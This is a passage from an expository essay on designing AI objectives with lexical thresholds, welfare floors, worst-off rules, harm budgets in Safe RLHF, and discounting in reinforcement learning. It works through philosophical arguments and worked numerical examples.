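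Arrhenius proved a more careful version, which Knutsson explains in the 2016 essay. One bad is strongly worse than another if any amount of it is worse than any amount of the other, and weakly worse if some amount of it is worse than any amount of the other. If torture is worse than discomfort in either sense, and every pair of amounts can be compared, then somewhere in the sequence one grade must be at least weakly worse than the grade just below it. Arrhenius finds such a break between adjacent grades implausible, but Wlodek Rabinowicz, his co-author on the subject, is not troubled by it.

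Justin Klocksiem defends such thresholds by accepting a break and placing it between discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and real pain, such as a broken bone. Mozaffar Qizilbash replies that terms like "serious" are vague, so a serious illness can be worse than any number of minor ones without an exact point where "minor" ends. His account may describe fairly how people judge, but software that compares numbers needs an exact cut-off or some rule for borderline cases. If it leaves those cases unranked, it may be unable to choose when a decision depends on them.

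An online essay, *Against negative utilitarianism*, illustrates the objection with boiling water that is cooled little by little until it causes only a slight inconvenience instead of a scald. Vinding (2020) answers in *Clarifying lexical thresholds* that a threshold should depend on how bad an experience feels, not on the strength of its cause. This correction is sensible, but the sequence argument works just as well when the steps are small differences in how bad the experience feels.

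*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Magnus Vinding, 2020) gives a more interesting answer. Suppose three seconds of torment are strongly worse than a stubbed toe, meaning worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one or two seconds are not. In a series that runs from a stubbed toe to one second of torment, then two, then three, the last item is strongly worse than the first, but no item is strongly worse than the one just before it.

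A formula with a ceiling produces this pattern. Let each second of torment count as 1, and let n stubbed toes count as 2.5 × n / (n + 1,000), which never reaches 2.5. Then 667 stubbed toes are slightly worse than one second of torment, and more than 4,000 are worse than two seconds, but no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three seconds of torment.

To keep the total below the ceiling, this formula counts the millionth stubbed toe for about a millionth as much as the first, although it hurts just as much. If each toe belongs to a different person, how much one person's pain counts depends on how many other people are in pain. Vinding's series also leaves Arrhenius's weaker break in place, since torment is still weakly worse than a stubbed toe. If we fill the gap between them with intermediate grades of pain, the break must fall between two adjacent grades.

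Someone who accepts every step of the sequence argument can still protect the torture victim in practice. A population of 10⁹⁹ people could never exist, so a steep but finite weight on severe suffering could rank torture as worse than any amount of discomfort that could really occur.

### Small risks of extreme suffering

Real decisions involve probabilities, and lexical rules handle them badly. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) first considers giving a death infinite disvalue. A doctor must choose between three drugs with a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs count as equally bad.

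Giving each outcome a pair of numbers solves that problem. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The three drugs then have expected scores of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and the safest one ranks first.

But the lexical rule still ranks options by the first number alone whenever they differ in it, however slightly. Suppose a policy would raise the welfare of all eight billion people by 10 units each, but also raise the probability of one extra case of torture by one in a billion. The policy scores (−0.000000001, 80 billion) and doing nothing scores (0, 0), so the rule ranks doing nothing higher. If the first number had a finite weight instead, the policy would be better unless that case of torture was at least as bad as the loss of 8 × 10¹⁹ units of welfare.

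The problem is common because almost any policy slightly raises or lowers the probability of extreme suffering. Exact ties therefore hardly ever occur, and the second number would almost never affect the choice.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) rejects three rules for applying lexical priority under risk. Applying it to any risk of harm would forbid nearly everything, while applying it only when the harm is certain would forbid almost nothing. The third rule, which sets a limit on acceptable risk, seems more reasonable, but it can permit two acts separately and forbid doing both.

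Suppose the limit is one in a million and two acts each carry a risk of 0.9 in a million. Each is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8 in a million. An AI system that made a billion such decisions a day would cause about 900 cases of extreme suffering daily without breaking the rule. If the limit covered all its decisions combined, the system could make only one of them.

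Huemer also tests a limit on the risk to each individual. A soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A 10% limit forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

Smith proposes ignoring tiny risks. If the cut-off is two in 100 million, someone may drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, even though the drive has a one-in-100-million chance of killing somebody. But the result can depend on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose 10 of 100 million painkillers are poisoned. Taking one at random can be described as a single risk of one in 10 million, which is too large to ignore, or as ten separate risks of one in 100 million, each small enough to ignore. To solve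 this, Smith proposes ignoring sufficiently abnormal outcomes, whatever their probability. That would avoid the counting problem, but a designer would then have to specify what counts as abnormal.

Vinding prefers to minimise the expected amount of extreme suffering. In one example, a billion small beings each have a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger beings each have a 51% chance. The expected number of beings capable of extreme suffering is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so the small beings get priority. The example also shows why a lexical theory need not ignore suffering that looks mild, since some of it may be worse than it appears. This makes the theory easier to apply, but the theory still rejects the policy that would benefit eight billion people. Vinding also warns against relying on expected values alone when the probabilities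 are unreliable.

Theories without lexical priority also have trouble with tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) proved in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory has one of three unwelcome features: it recommends risking enormous gains at terrible odds for still larger ones, it gives up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk (lexical priority is an extreme case of this), or it denies that "better than" is transitive.

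### Ranked objectives in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own lexical methods. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced the original thresholded method in 1998. A designer ranks several objectives and gives each one except the last a threshold, beyond which further improvement counts for nothing. For every available action, the agent estimates a Q-value for each objective, which is the return it can expect after taking that action. As *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method, the agent replaces each estimate with

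min(threshold, Q-value)

All actions that reach the first threshold tie, and the agent uses the next objective to choose between them. If no action reaches the first threshold, the agent takes the one that comes closest.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) examines how such methods perform when outcomes depend on chance. In its test task, Space Traders, a ship must fly from planet A to planet B and back. The agent should take as little time as possible while succeeding at least 88% of the time. The table shows four of the nine possible plans.

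| Outward trip | Return trip | Probability of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.61 |

The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, but an agent that chooses one step at a time can miss it. Once the agent has reached planet B, flying back directly succeeds 90% of the time. That is above the threshold and faster than the indirect route, so the agent chooses it. Because it will return directly, flying out directly as well would lower the overall success rate to 81%, which is too low. It must therefore fly out indirectly, and the round trip takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5. To choose correctly at B, the agent would have to account for the runs in which the ship never arrives.

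Small errors can matter just as much. Teleporting back from B is instant and succeeds 85% of the time. If the agent overestimates its success rate by three percentage points, teleporting appears to meet the threshold and the agent prefers it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an error of that size would usually lead only to an action almost as good as the best one.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes another failure. An agent in a maze should reach a goal and, as a lower priority, avoid bad tiles. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the threshold is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Only the final move into the goal has a value of 1, and earlier moves are worth 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Since these fall short of the threshold, the agent takes the fastest route to the goal and ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every move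 that keeps the goal reachable is worth 1, so the agent has no reason ever to finish.

Their alternative adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, improving one objective at a time while trying not to make the more important ones worse. It produced an agent that succeeded in 90% of episodes in 7 of 10 training runs in a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, but in only 4 of 10 in a maze where reaching the goal came first. This improves on a method that fails completely, but it is far from reliable.

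Stronger guarantees exist for strict rankings, in which the agent improves each objective as far as it can before considering the next. Skalse and colleagues proved in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, their algorithms converge on the best policy for such a ranking. The algorithms treat nearly equal values as ties, so the lower objectives still have some influence. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the proof does not guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

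Choosing the thresholds is also difficult. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier methods because designers must repeatedly tune the thresholds to the scale of the rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which uses ranked objectives to make agents obey norms, calls the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

Developers have begun to apply the idea to language models. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a model with about 30 billion parameters to put correct answers before concise ones. They first trained specialist models for different objectives. The main model wrote answers, and a program checked each one against the objectives in order of importance. The first objective that an answer failed determined which specialist would correct it. The program then removed any part of the correction that worked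 against a more important objective.

With two specialists, the model kept all of their gains in accuracy and reasoning quality on competition maths, and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. With four, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, while the next best method kept about 57%. Jang and colleagues describe their method as a local heuristic, so the results do not show that the model will always put correctness first.

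### Shared structure, different thresholds

These systems use the structure of lexical priority, but none of their objectives measures anyone's suffering. Their top priorities include delivering cargo, reaching a square in a maze and answering a maths question correctly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* may be the closest in subject, since it studies networks that learn to care, but it ranks what is permitted above the agent's own value.

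Mayerfeld's threshold marks a level of suffering that no amount of bliss can make up for, whereas a threshold in reinforcement learning marks the point at which an objective is satisfied well enough. An agent in Space Traders, for example, may fail 12% of the time and still meet its target.

A developer could combine the two by requiring the agent to keep the expected number of people who suffer beyond Mayerfeld's threshold within a set limit before it pursues anything else. A limit of zero would rule out almost every action. Any higher limit would be a version of Huemer's acceptable risk. If the limit applied to each episode separately, splitting one long task into 1,000 episodes would allow the agent to cause up to 1,000 times as much extreme suffering.

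## Welfare floors and worst-off rules

An objective can favour the badly off without giving extreme suffering lexical priority. It can set a floor, a welfare level to bring everyone up to, and give less or no weight to gains above it. It can also consider only the worst-off person, or give a gain more weight the lower the recipient's welfare. These rules often favour helping different people, and under some of them, removing a badly off person counts as just as good as helping them.

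### Four rules and one example

Let w be a person's welfare and f the floor.

- A head count gives value = −(number of people with w below f).
- A shortfall sum gives value = −(sum of f − w over everyone below f).
- A worst-off rule, also called maximin, gives value = the lowest w.
- Prioritarianism gives value = sum of g(w), where g always rises but becomes flatter as w increases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* applies g to each person's lifetime welfare. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* presents both the prioritarian sum and the plain utilitarian sum as ways to rank government policies.

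Suppose the floor is 10, five people are at 9 and one is at 2. A planner has 5 units of welfare to distribute. The table uses the square root for g. Lower numbers are better in its first two rows.

| Measure | At the start | One unit to each of the five | All five units to the one | The person at 2 is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People below 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Total shortfall | 13 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
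| Lowest welfare | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Sum of square roots | 16.41 | 17.23 | 17.65 | 15.00 |

The head count favours giving the five units to the five people at 9, because one unit lifts each of them to the floor, while all five would still leave the person at 2 below it. It would even favour taking a unit from the person at 2 to bring one more person from 9 to 10. The worst-off rule favours giving the five units to the person at 2. The shortfall sum ranks the two options equally, since every unit below the floor counts the same.

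Prioritarianism also favours the person at 2, but how strongly depends on g. With the square root, helping that person is still better even if about 40% of the help is lost. Adding 100 to every welfare level puts the five at 109 and the one at 102. The square root is much closer to linear in that range, so a loss of more than about 2% would reverse the ranking. With a curved g, a constant offset can therefore change a ranking even when the number of people is fixed.

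### When the badly off can disappear

Removing the person at 2 cuts the total shortfall from 13 to 5. Raising that person to the floor cuts it by the same amount but takes 8 units. The two options also tie under the worst-off rule, because the lowest welfare is 9 either way. If the planner has only 5 units to give, both rules rank removal above anything the planner could do for the person. Removing the person lowers the sum of square roots by 1.41, because that sum's critical level here is zero.

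The score of an objective that covers only current residents or users can improve when a badly off person leaves, just as an average can. If the objective covers everyone who ever lives, its score can still improve when a badly off person is never born.

A head count can measure the number of people below the floor, the share below it, or the number with enough, and these measures agree only while the population is fixed. Suppose the five people have reached 10 and the sixth is still at 2. Adding six more people at 10 leaves the number below the floor at one, halves the share below it from 17% to 8%, and raises the number with enough from five to 11. Removing the person at 2 reduces the number and share below the floor to zero but leaves the number with enough unchanged. An objective that maximised the number with enough would therefore not reward the removal, but it would rank 11 people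 exactly at the floor above ten people at 100.

### The case for a floor

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters most is whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt wrote its best-known statement in 1987. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, read Frankfurt as proposing to maximise the number of people above the threshold. They object that this rule ignores any gain that doesn't move someone above the threshold, and that it can recommend a very unequal distribution when there isn't enough for everybody.

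Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, defends a different version by criticizing the alternatives. Suppose one person has a welfare level of 8.9 and 1,000 people are at 9.1, all in serious pain. Under a worst-off rule, it is better to give the one person a chocolate, which raises their welfare to 9, than to raise the 1,000 to 100.

Prioritarianism takes into account how many people benefit, but Crisp thinks it gives this too much influence. In his example, raising someone's welfare from 1 to 2 has a weight of 100, raising it from 2 to 3 has a weight of 99, and so on down to 3 for raising it from 98 to 99. Raising ten poor people from 1 to 51 is then worth 37,750, while giving chocolates to 15,000 rich people, which raises each from 98 to 99, is worth 45,000. Prioritarianism therefore favors giving out the chocolates. Steeper weights only increase the number of rich people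 needed to outweigh the poor.

Crisp also doubts that priority makes sense among people who are all well off. If some people are at 80 and others at 90, he sees no reason to favour the people at 80 when handing out fine wine. His own principle gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the level at which an impartial observer would feel compassion, and no priority to anyone above it. Below that level, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipients are, the more of them there are and the larger it is.

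With the threshold at 25, the principle ranks raising one person from 22 to 24 above raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this drawback, arguing that the person at 22 is a proper object of compassion and the others are not. This is hard to square with his complaint about the worst-off rule, which also let a small gain for one person override enormous gains for people slightly better off. The difference is that the gain from 22 to 24 is supposed to be non-trivial, while the gain from the chocolate was trivial.

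He raises another problem for any threshold set at the same welfare level for all creatures. Suppose the threshold is 5, a contented dog is at 3, and 1,000 people in considerable pain are at 6. Giving the dog better biscuits to bring it to 4 would then take priority over raising all the people to 20.

### Combining a floor with a critical level

Bossert and colleagues turn ideas like Crisp's into a formula that also works when the number of people can change. It ranks outcomes in two steps:

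1. Compare the sum of g(w) − a over people below the floor.
2. If those sums are equal, compare the sum of g(w) − b over everyone else.

The constant a is at least as large as any value g takes below the floor, so each person below the floor contributes a negative number, and removing one of them improves the ranking. If a is extremely large, differences in welfare below the floor hardly matter, and the first step comes close to counting the people below the floor. The constant b is the value of g at the critical level.

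Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical level can't be lower than the floor. Suppose the floor is 10 and the critical level is 6, so a person at 6 adds nothing to the first sum and a person at 8 adds a positive amount. Raising the person at 8 to 12 would take them out of the first sum and so lower it. Because this sum has priority, the rule would count the improvement as a loss.

They also show that such a rule avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions only when the floor is at zero and the critical level is above zero. With a critical level of 2, for example, 101 people at 1 rank below ten people at 10, as they do under ordinary critical-level utilitarianism. But unlike under the ordinary version, adding one person at −1 is worse than adding any number of people at 1, because only the person at −1 is below the floor.

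Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, study the simpler version in which the floor and the critical level are the same. This version implies the repugnant conclusion if the shared level is zero and the sadistic conclusion if it is positive. For example, with a plain sum of shortfalls below a floor of 10, adding three people at 5 increases the total shortfall by 15, while adding one person at −1 increases it by only 11, so adding the person with negative welfare counts as better.

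Setting the floor at zero avoids this problem, but the floor then can't serve as a poverty line, because it gives priority only to people whose lives are not worth living. The poor people at welfare level 1 in Sakamoto's example would get none. The rule also has the same problem with small risks as other rules that use lexical priority.

If there is enough for everyone to reach the floor, the two-step rule gives much the same result as maximising the total on condition that nobody falls below it. Bossert and colleagues cite experiments from 1992 in which people preferred a floor combined with maximising the total to both pure utilitarianism and a worst-off rule. But the condition on its own gives no guidance when no available option meets it. Engineers who put hard limits into an objective face the same problem.

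### Training for the worst-served group

Developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's judgements, which lets a majority outvote a minority. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace this with a worst-off rule over groups of raters. Their method trains a language model to maximise

(lowest expected reward among the groups) − β × (distance from the starting model)

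The second term discourages large changes to the model, and β sets how strongly.

The method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats. The developer therefore doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. At each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

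In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Trained with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews, while training with the worst-off rule made them both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4 simulated the human raters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

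The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, judged first by group A's preferences and then by group B's. In the last column, A is the majority.

| Pair of groups | Worst-off rule | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
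| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The worst-off rule did 10 to 15 points better for group B than the single reward trained on lopsided data, and it did no worse for group A. But the researchers say they fitted the rule's reward models to an equal mix of raters, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the rule's advantage for group B is only 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so gaps of this size could be noise, although the rule did better for group B in all three pairs.

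The usual alternative to maximizing the lowest group's reward is to maximize a weighted sum of all the groups' rewards. *MPO* (2025) explains that the lowest reward among the groups equals the lowest weighted average that any choice of weights could produce. Training for the worst-served group therefore amounts to using a weighted sum whose weights keep shifting to whichever group is doing worst. A group's size doesn't affect its weight, so a group of three raters could determine how the model treats three thousand others.

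Identifying the worst-served group also requires comparing reward levels across models. Chakraborty and colleagues fit their reward models to choices between pairs of answers, and these choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. Suppose group A's expected reward is 2 and group B's is 3, so A counts as worse served. Adding 2 to every reward from A's model would not change its predictions, but B would then count as worse served. Without a rule for fixing each model's zero, which group counts as worst off may depend on an arbitrary offset left by training.

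### Training with a harm budget

A floor can also take the form of a limit that the system must respect while it maximises something else. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies this idea to language models that should be both helpful and harmless. Besides a reward model for helpfulness, it uses a cost model that scores how harmful an answer is. The training problem, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it, is

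maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is the harm budget. Raters supply two kinds of judgement for the cost model: which of two answers is safer, and whether each is safe at all. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the resulting loss function, which pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

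To enforce the budget, the algorithm turns the problem into a single score,

reward − λ × (cost − d)

and keeps adjusting λ, which acts as the price of harm in units of helpfulness. When average cost exceeds the budget, the price rises, and when average cost is below it, the price falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the update as

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × J

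where α is a step size and J measures how far average cost is above the budget. With α at 0.1 and J at 0.5, a λ of 1 rises to 1.05, but a λ of 10 jumps to about 16.5. The price can therefore climb quickly once it is high. Both methods also divide by 1 + λ, so at a λ of 10 helpfulness has only about 9% of the total weight.

Later methods change what the limit applies to or when it takes effect. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

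### What the budget hides

Suppose a developer has a harm budget of 10 and must choose one of three finished models.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 |
| B | 50.1 | 10 |
| C | 90 | 10.1 |

The budget rules out C, so the developer has to choose B, which is slightly more helpful than A. This accepts 8 extra units of harm for 0.1 units of helpfulness compared with A, as if harm had almost no weight. But it also gives up 39.9 units of helpfulness to avoid 0.1 units of harm compared with C, as if a unit of harm counted as much as at least 399 units of helpfulness. No fixed weight on harm would lead to B. The developer would choose C if a unit of harm counted as much as 1 unit of helpfulness, and A if it counted as much as 10.

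Training can soften the jump, because the budget applies to average harm and a model can mix behaviors. A model that acted like C about 98.8% of the time and like A otherwise would stay within the budget and reach a helpfulness of 89.5. The penalty per unit of harm would then be about 4.9 units of helpfulness at the budget, and still zero below it.

Averaging can also hide harmful answers, because safe answers have negative costs that offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. Nine answers at −1 and one at 9 have an average cost of zero, so they satisfy a limit of zero even though one answer is badly harmful. If the nine safe answers had even lower costs, the tenth could be worse and the average would still meet the limit. Counting every safe answer as zero would prevent this offsetting, and a limit on the whole distribution of costs may also make it harder.

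### A worst-off term and a risk limit for vehicles

A self-driving car distributes risk among people whenever it chooses how fast to drive or how much room to leave a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines a worst-off term with a limit on risk. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not on age or sex.

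The planner then checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk. If some paths pass this and its other checks, it chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If none do, it ignores comfort and time and minimises the risk cost alone. This deals with the problem of an unreachable floor, since the planner can still rank the options. Risk below the limit still affects the choice between acceptable paths, because it remains in the combined cost.

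The risk cost is

w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality of risk + w₃ × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility

The third term is the worst-off rule. It uses the worst harm anyone could suffer on a path, however unlikely. Because this ignores probability, an exponent γ of at least 1 reduces the size of the harm to compensate. The last term gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, such as someone breaking traffic rules.

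Dividing total risk by the number of road users gives each person's risk less weight against travel time on a busier street. A cyclist's risk of 0.01 adds 0.005 to the average when there are two road users and 0.0005 when there are 20, so a tenth as much time saved would outweigh it. The division doesn't change which path has the lowest average risk, because all the paths at a given moment involve the same road users.

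The responsibility term, as printed, is a sum rather than an average. With ten road users, the first term adds a tenth of each person's risk, while the responsibility term subtracts half the risk of a person who bears half the responsibility. Together, these terms would reward the car for putting that person in more danger. This is presumably a slip, because Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner should never seek to raise such a person's risk without any benefit.

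They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility term. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. But in the crashes that occurred, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same with both planners. The researchers attribute this to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model. The test also can't show how much the worst-off term contributed, because the planner used its remaining terms together.

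It is still unsettled whose risk a planner should minimise. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that most planners do not distinguish between road users' different perspectives on risk, and proposes a planner that can switch between them.

### Are limits easier to inspect than weights?

Designers can defend explicit limits because people can understand and dispute them. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that a stated maximum risk makes a car's behaviour more transparent and lets society debate how much danger to accept in return for mobility. Society already makes this trade-off implicitly when it sets speed limits.

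A published maximum risk has an advantage over a weight because an inspector could compare it with the risks a car recorded. A weight of 0.3 on the worst-off term can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of every other term. But the advantage depends on the units. A maximum probability of serious injury has a meaning outside the software, while a cost of zero in a harm model reflects where its raters drew the line between safe and unsafe. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their maximum to be set by public agreement. Because the planner applies it to one manoeuvre at a time, the public would also need to know how many manoeuvres a car makes in a year.

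## Discounting later welfare

Discounting makes welfare count for less the later it occurs, whereas a floor or a priority weight makes it count for more or less depending on how well off the recipient is. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the weight γᵗ on a reward t steps away falls to 37% after 100 steps and 0.66% after 500. If each step is a year and the rewards measure people's welfare, one life now counts as much as about 152 equally good lives 500 years from now.

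| Discount factor per year | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years | Lives in 500 years that equal one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.0066 | 152 |
| 0.97 | 0.048 | 0.00000024 | 4.1 million |
| 0.95 | 0.0059 | 0.000000000007 | 137 billion |

The length of a time step matters as much as the discount factor. If an engineer copies a factor of 0.99 from a video game into a system that makes one decision a day, the system will weight welfare a year from now at about 0.026 times welfare today.

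Discounting shrinks later harms as well as later benefits, so an agent can raise its return by postponing a harm. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an agent for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent received −100 for a patient's death and used a discount factor of 0.99. A death after 10 steps lowers the return by about 90 points, and a death after 20 steps lowers it by about 82. With a factor of 0.9, the reductions would be about 35 and 12. Extra time benefits a patient, but here the discount factor sets its value, whether or not any doctor or patient agrees with the figure.

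### Three reasons to discount

Economists usually quote a discount rate, the percentage by which the weight falls each year. Their standard formula, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, applies to money:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. With growth of 2% a year, the ηg term alone then gives a discount rate of 2%. If later people turn out poorer, g is negative and the rate falls.

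This reason does not apply to an objective that measures welfare. Richer people's welfare scores already reflect how little an extra pound benefits them, so applying the market interest rate to those scores would count the same fact twice.

Another reason to discount later welfare is that humanity may go extinct first. If the chance of extinction is 1% each year, expected welfare falls by 1% with each later year, as it would with an annual discount factor of 0.99. But anyone who defends 0.99 for this reason must accept that humanity has less than a one-in-150 chance of lasting 500 years. A fixed factor also stays the same when a policy makes extinction less likely, so that benefit isn't counted.

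Pure time preference is the part of δ that the risk of extinction doesn't explain. It discounts welfare merely for coming later, and most of the moral dispute is about whether it should be zero.

Pure time preference affects people who are alive at the same time, not only the unborn. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, explains that the standard formula weights each moment of a person's life by its date. If two people born 25 years apart each have an equally good year at age 70, a 3% rate makes the older person's year count about twice as much as the younger person's. *"Future generations" are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012) uses such a comparison to argue that discounting discriminates against young people today.

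### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible" in 1928, although he also studied discounted models. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit (1981) objected to economists approving public projects only if the discounted benefits exceed the discounted costs. He and the economist Tyler Cowen developed the argument in a 1992 essay.

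Critics of discounting later welfare compare time with space. Nobody thinks that an injury matters less for each mile between the victim and the person who caused it. Distant effects are often harder to predict, and distant people are often richer or poorer than we are, but planners can account for those facts directly. They can do the same for effects that are distant in time. If a benefit 200 years away is uncertain, a planner should multiply it by its probability. That probability may be high for some effects, such as radiation from buried waste, and low for others, but a single discount rate treats them alike.

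Mogensen notes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. Economists are more divided, partly because some take the rate from market prices and others from ethics. Millner and Heal (2021) review both approaches in *Choosing the Future*. Market prices show how people trade their own present consumption against their own future consumption, so they can't show what people born in 2300 would have been willing to pay.

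### The case for it

One mathematical defence of discounting is that if every year counts equally, a stream of 1 unit of welfare a year forever and a stream of 2 a year forever both have an infinite sum. Adding a rule that a stream is better if it is ahead in every year settles this case, but the economist Tjalling Koopmans found a deeper difficulty in 1960. He considered rankings that give every endless stream a score, respond to the first period, change only slightly when welfare changes slightly, and keep two streams in the same order when the same first period is added in front of both. He proved that, under a few further conditions, such a ranking must sometimes be impatient, meaning that it favours the stream in which the better of two periods comes first.

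The proof doesn't establish how much to discount later welfare, since a discount factor of 0.999999 satisfies its conditions as well as 0.95 does. Anyone who thinks, as Blackorby and colleagues do, that the universe will end can avoid the problem by adding up welfare over a finite number of years.

Zero discounting can also require people now to give up a great deal. Suppose a generation could give up 100 units of welfare to raise welfare by 0.01 units in every later year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the total gain is worth only 0.99 units, far less than the sacrifice. Without discounting, the gain equals the sacrifice after 10,000 years and keeps growing, so the generation should make the sacrifice. Later generations may face the same choice. Parfit's answer was that morality may limit how much anyone has to give up, for the present or the future. This seems better than discounting,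 which also gives less weight to later harms that we could avoid with little sacrifice.

Mogensen argues that special ties can morally justify a positive discount rate, despite two earlier objections from Parfit. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and people alive today may have closer ties to their grandchildren's generation than to people in the year 3000. Parfit objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms, and that their effect should level off, since even complete strangers count for something. If Mogensen is right, the ties justify discounting for people who have them, but it is less clear why an AI system that advises governments around the world should share them.

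### Dictatorship of the present

In 1996, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky described a more general fault in discounted sums. A ranking is a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it places one stream of welfare above another, there is some date after which no change in welfare could reverse the order. Every discounted sum has this property if there is a limit to how much welfare one year can contain.

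For example, suppose yearly welfare always lies between 0 and 100 and the factor is 0.99. Everything from year T onwards can change the comparison by at most

100 × 0.99ᵀ / (1 − 0.99)

which drops below 1 when T reaches 917. If one plan is ahead by a single unit after 917 years, it therefore wins even if everyone afterwards has the worst possible life under that plan and the best possible life under the other. A higher factor postpones the date but never removes it.

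An AI system could give the present this kind of power even without a discount factor. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* warns that learning an objective by pooling existing agents' preferences may have the same result.

### Why reinforcement learning discounts

Engineers rarely choose a discount factor because of a view about future people. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes tasks that have discounting built in, such as investments that earn interest, from tasks where the discount factor is an artificial part of the learning method.

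An artificial discount factor γ keeps an endless sum finite and also makes learning more stable. Many methods start with a guess about how good each situation is, then repeatedly replace it with the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of what follows. In the basic version, each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, which guarantees that the error shrinks only if γ is below 1. A lower γ also makes estimates less noisy, because it gives less weight to distant rewards, which depend on many chance events.

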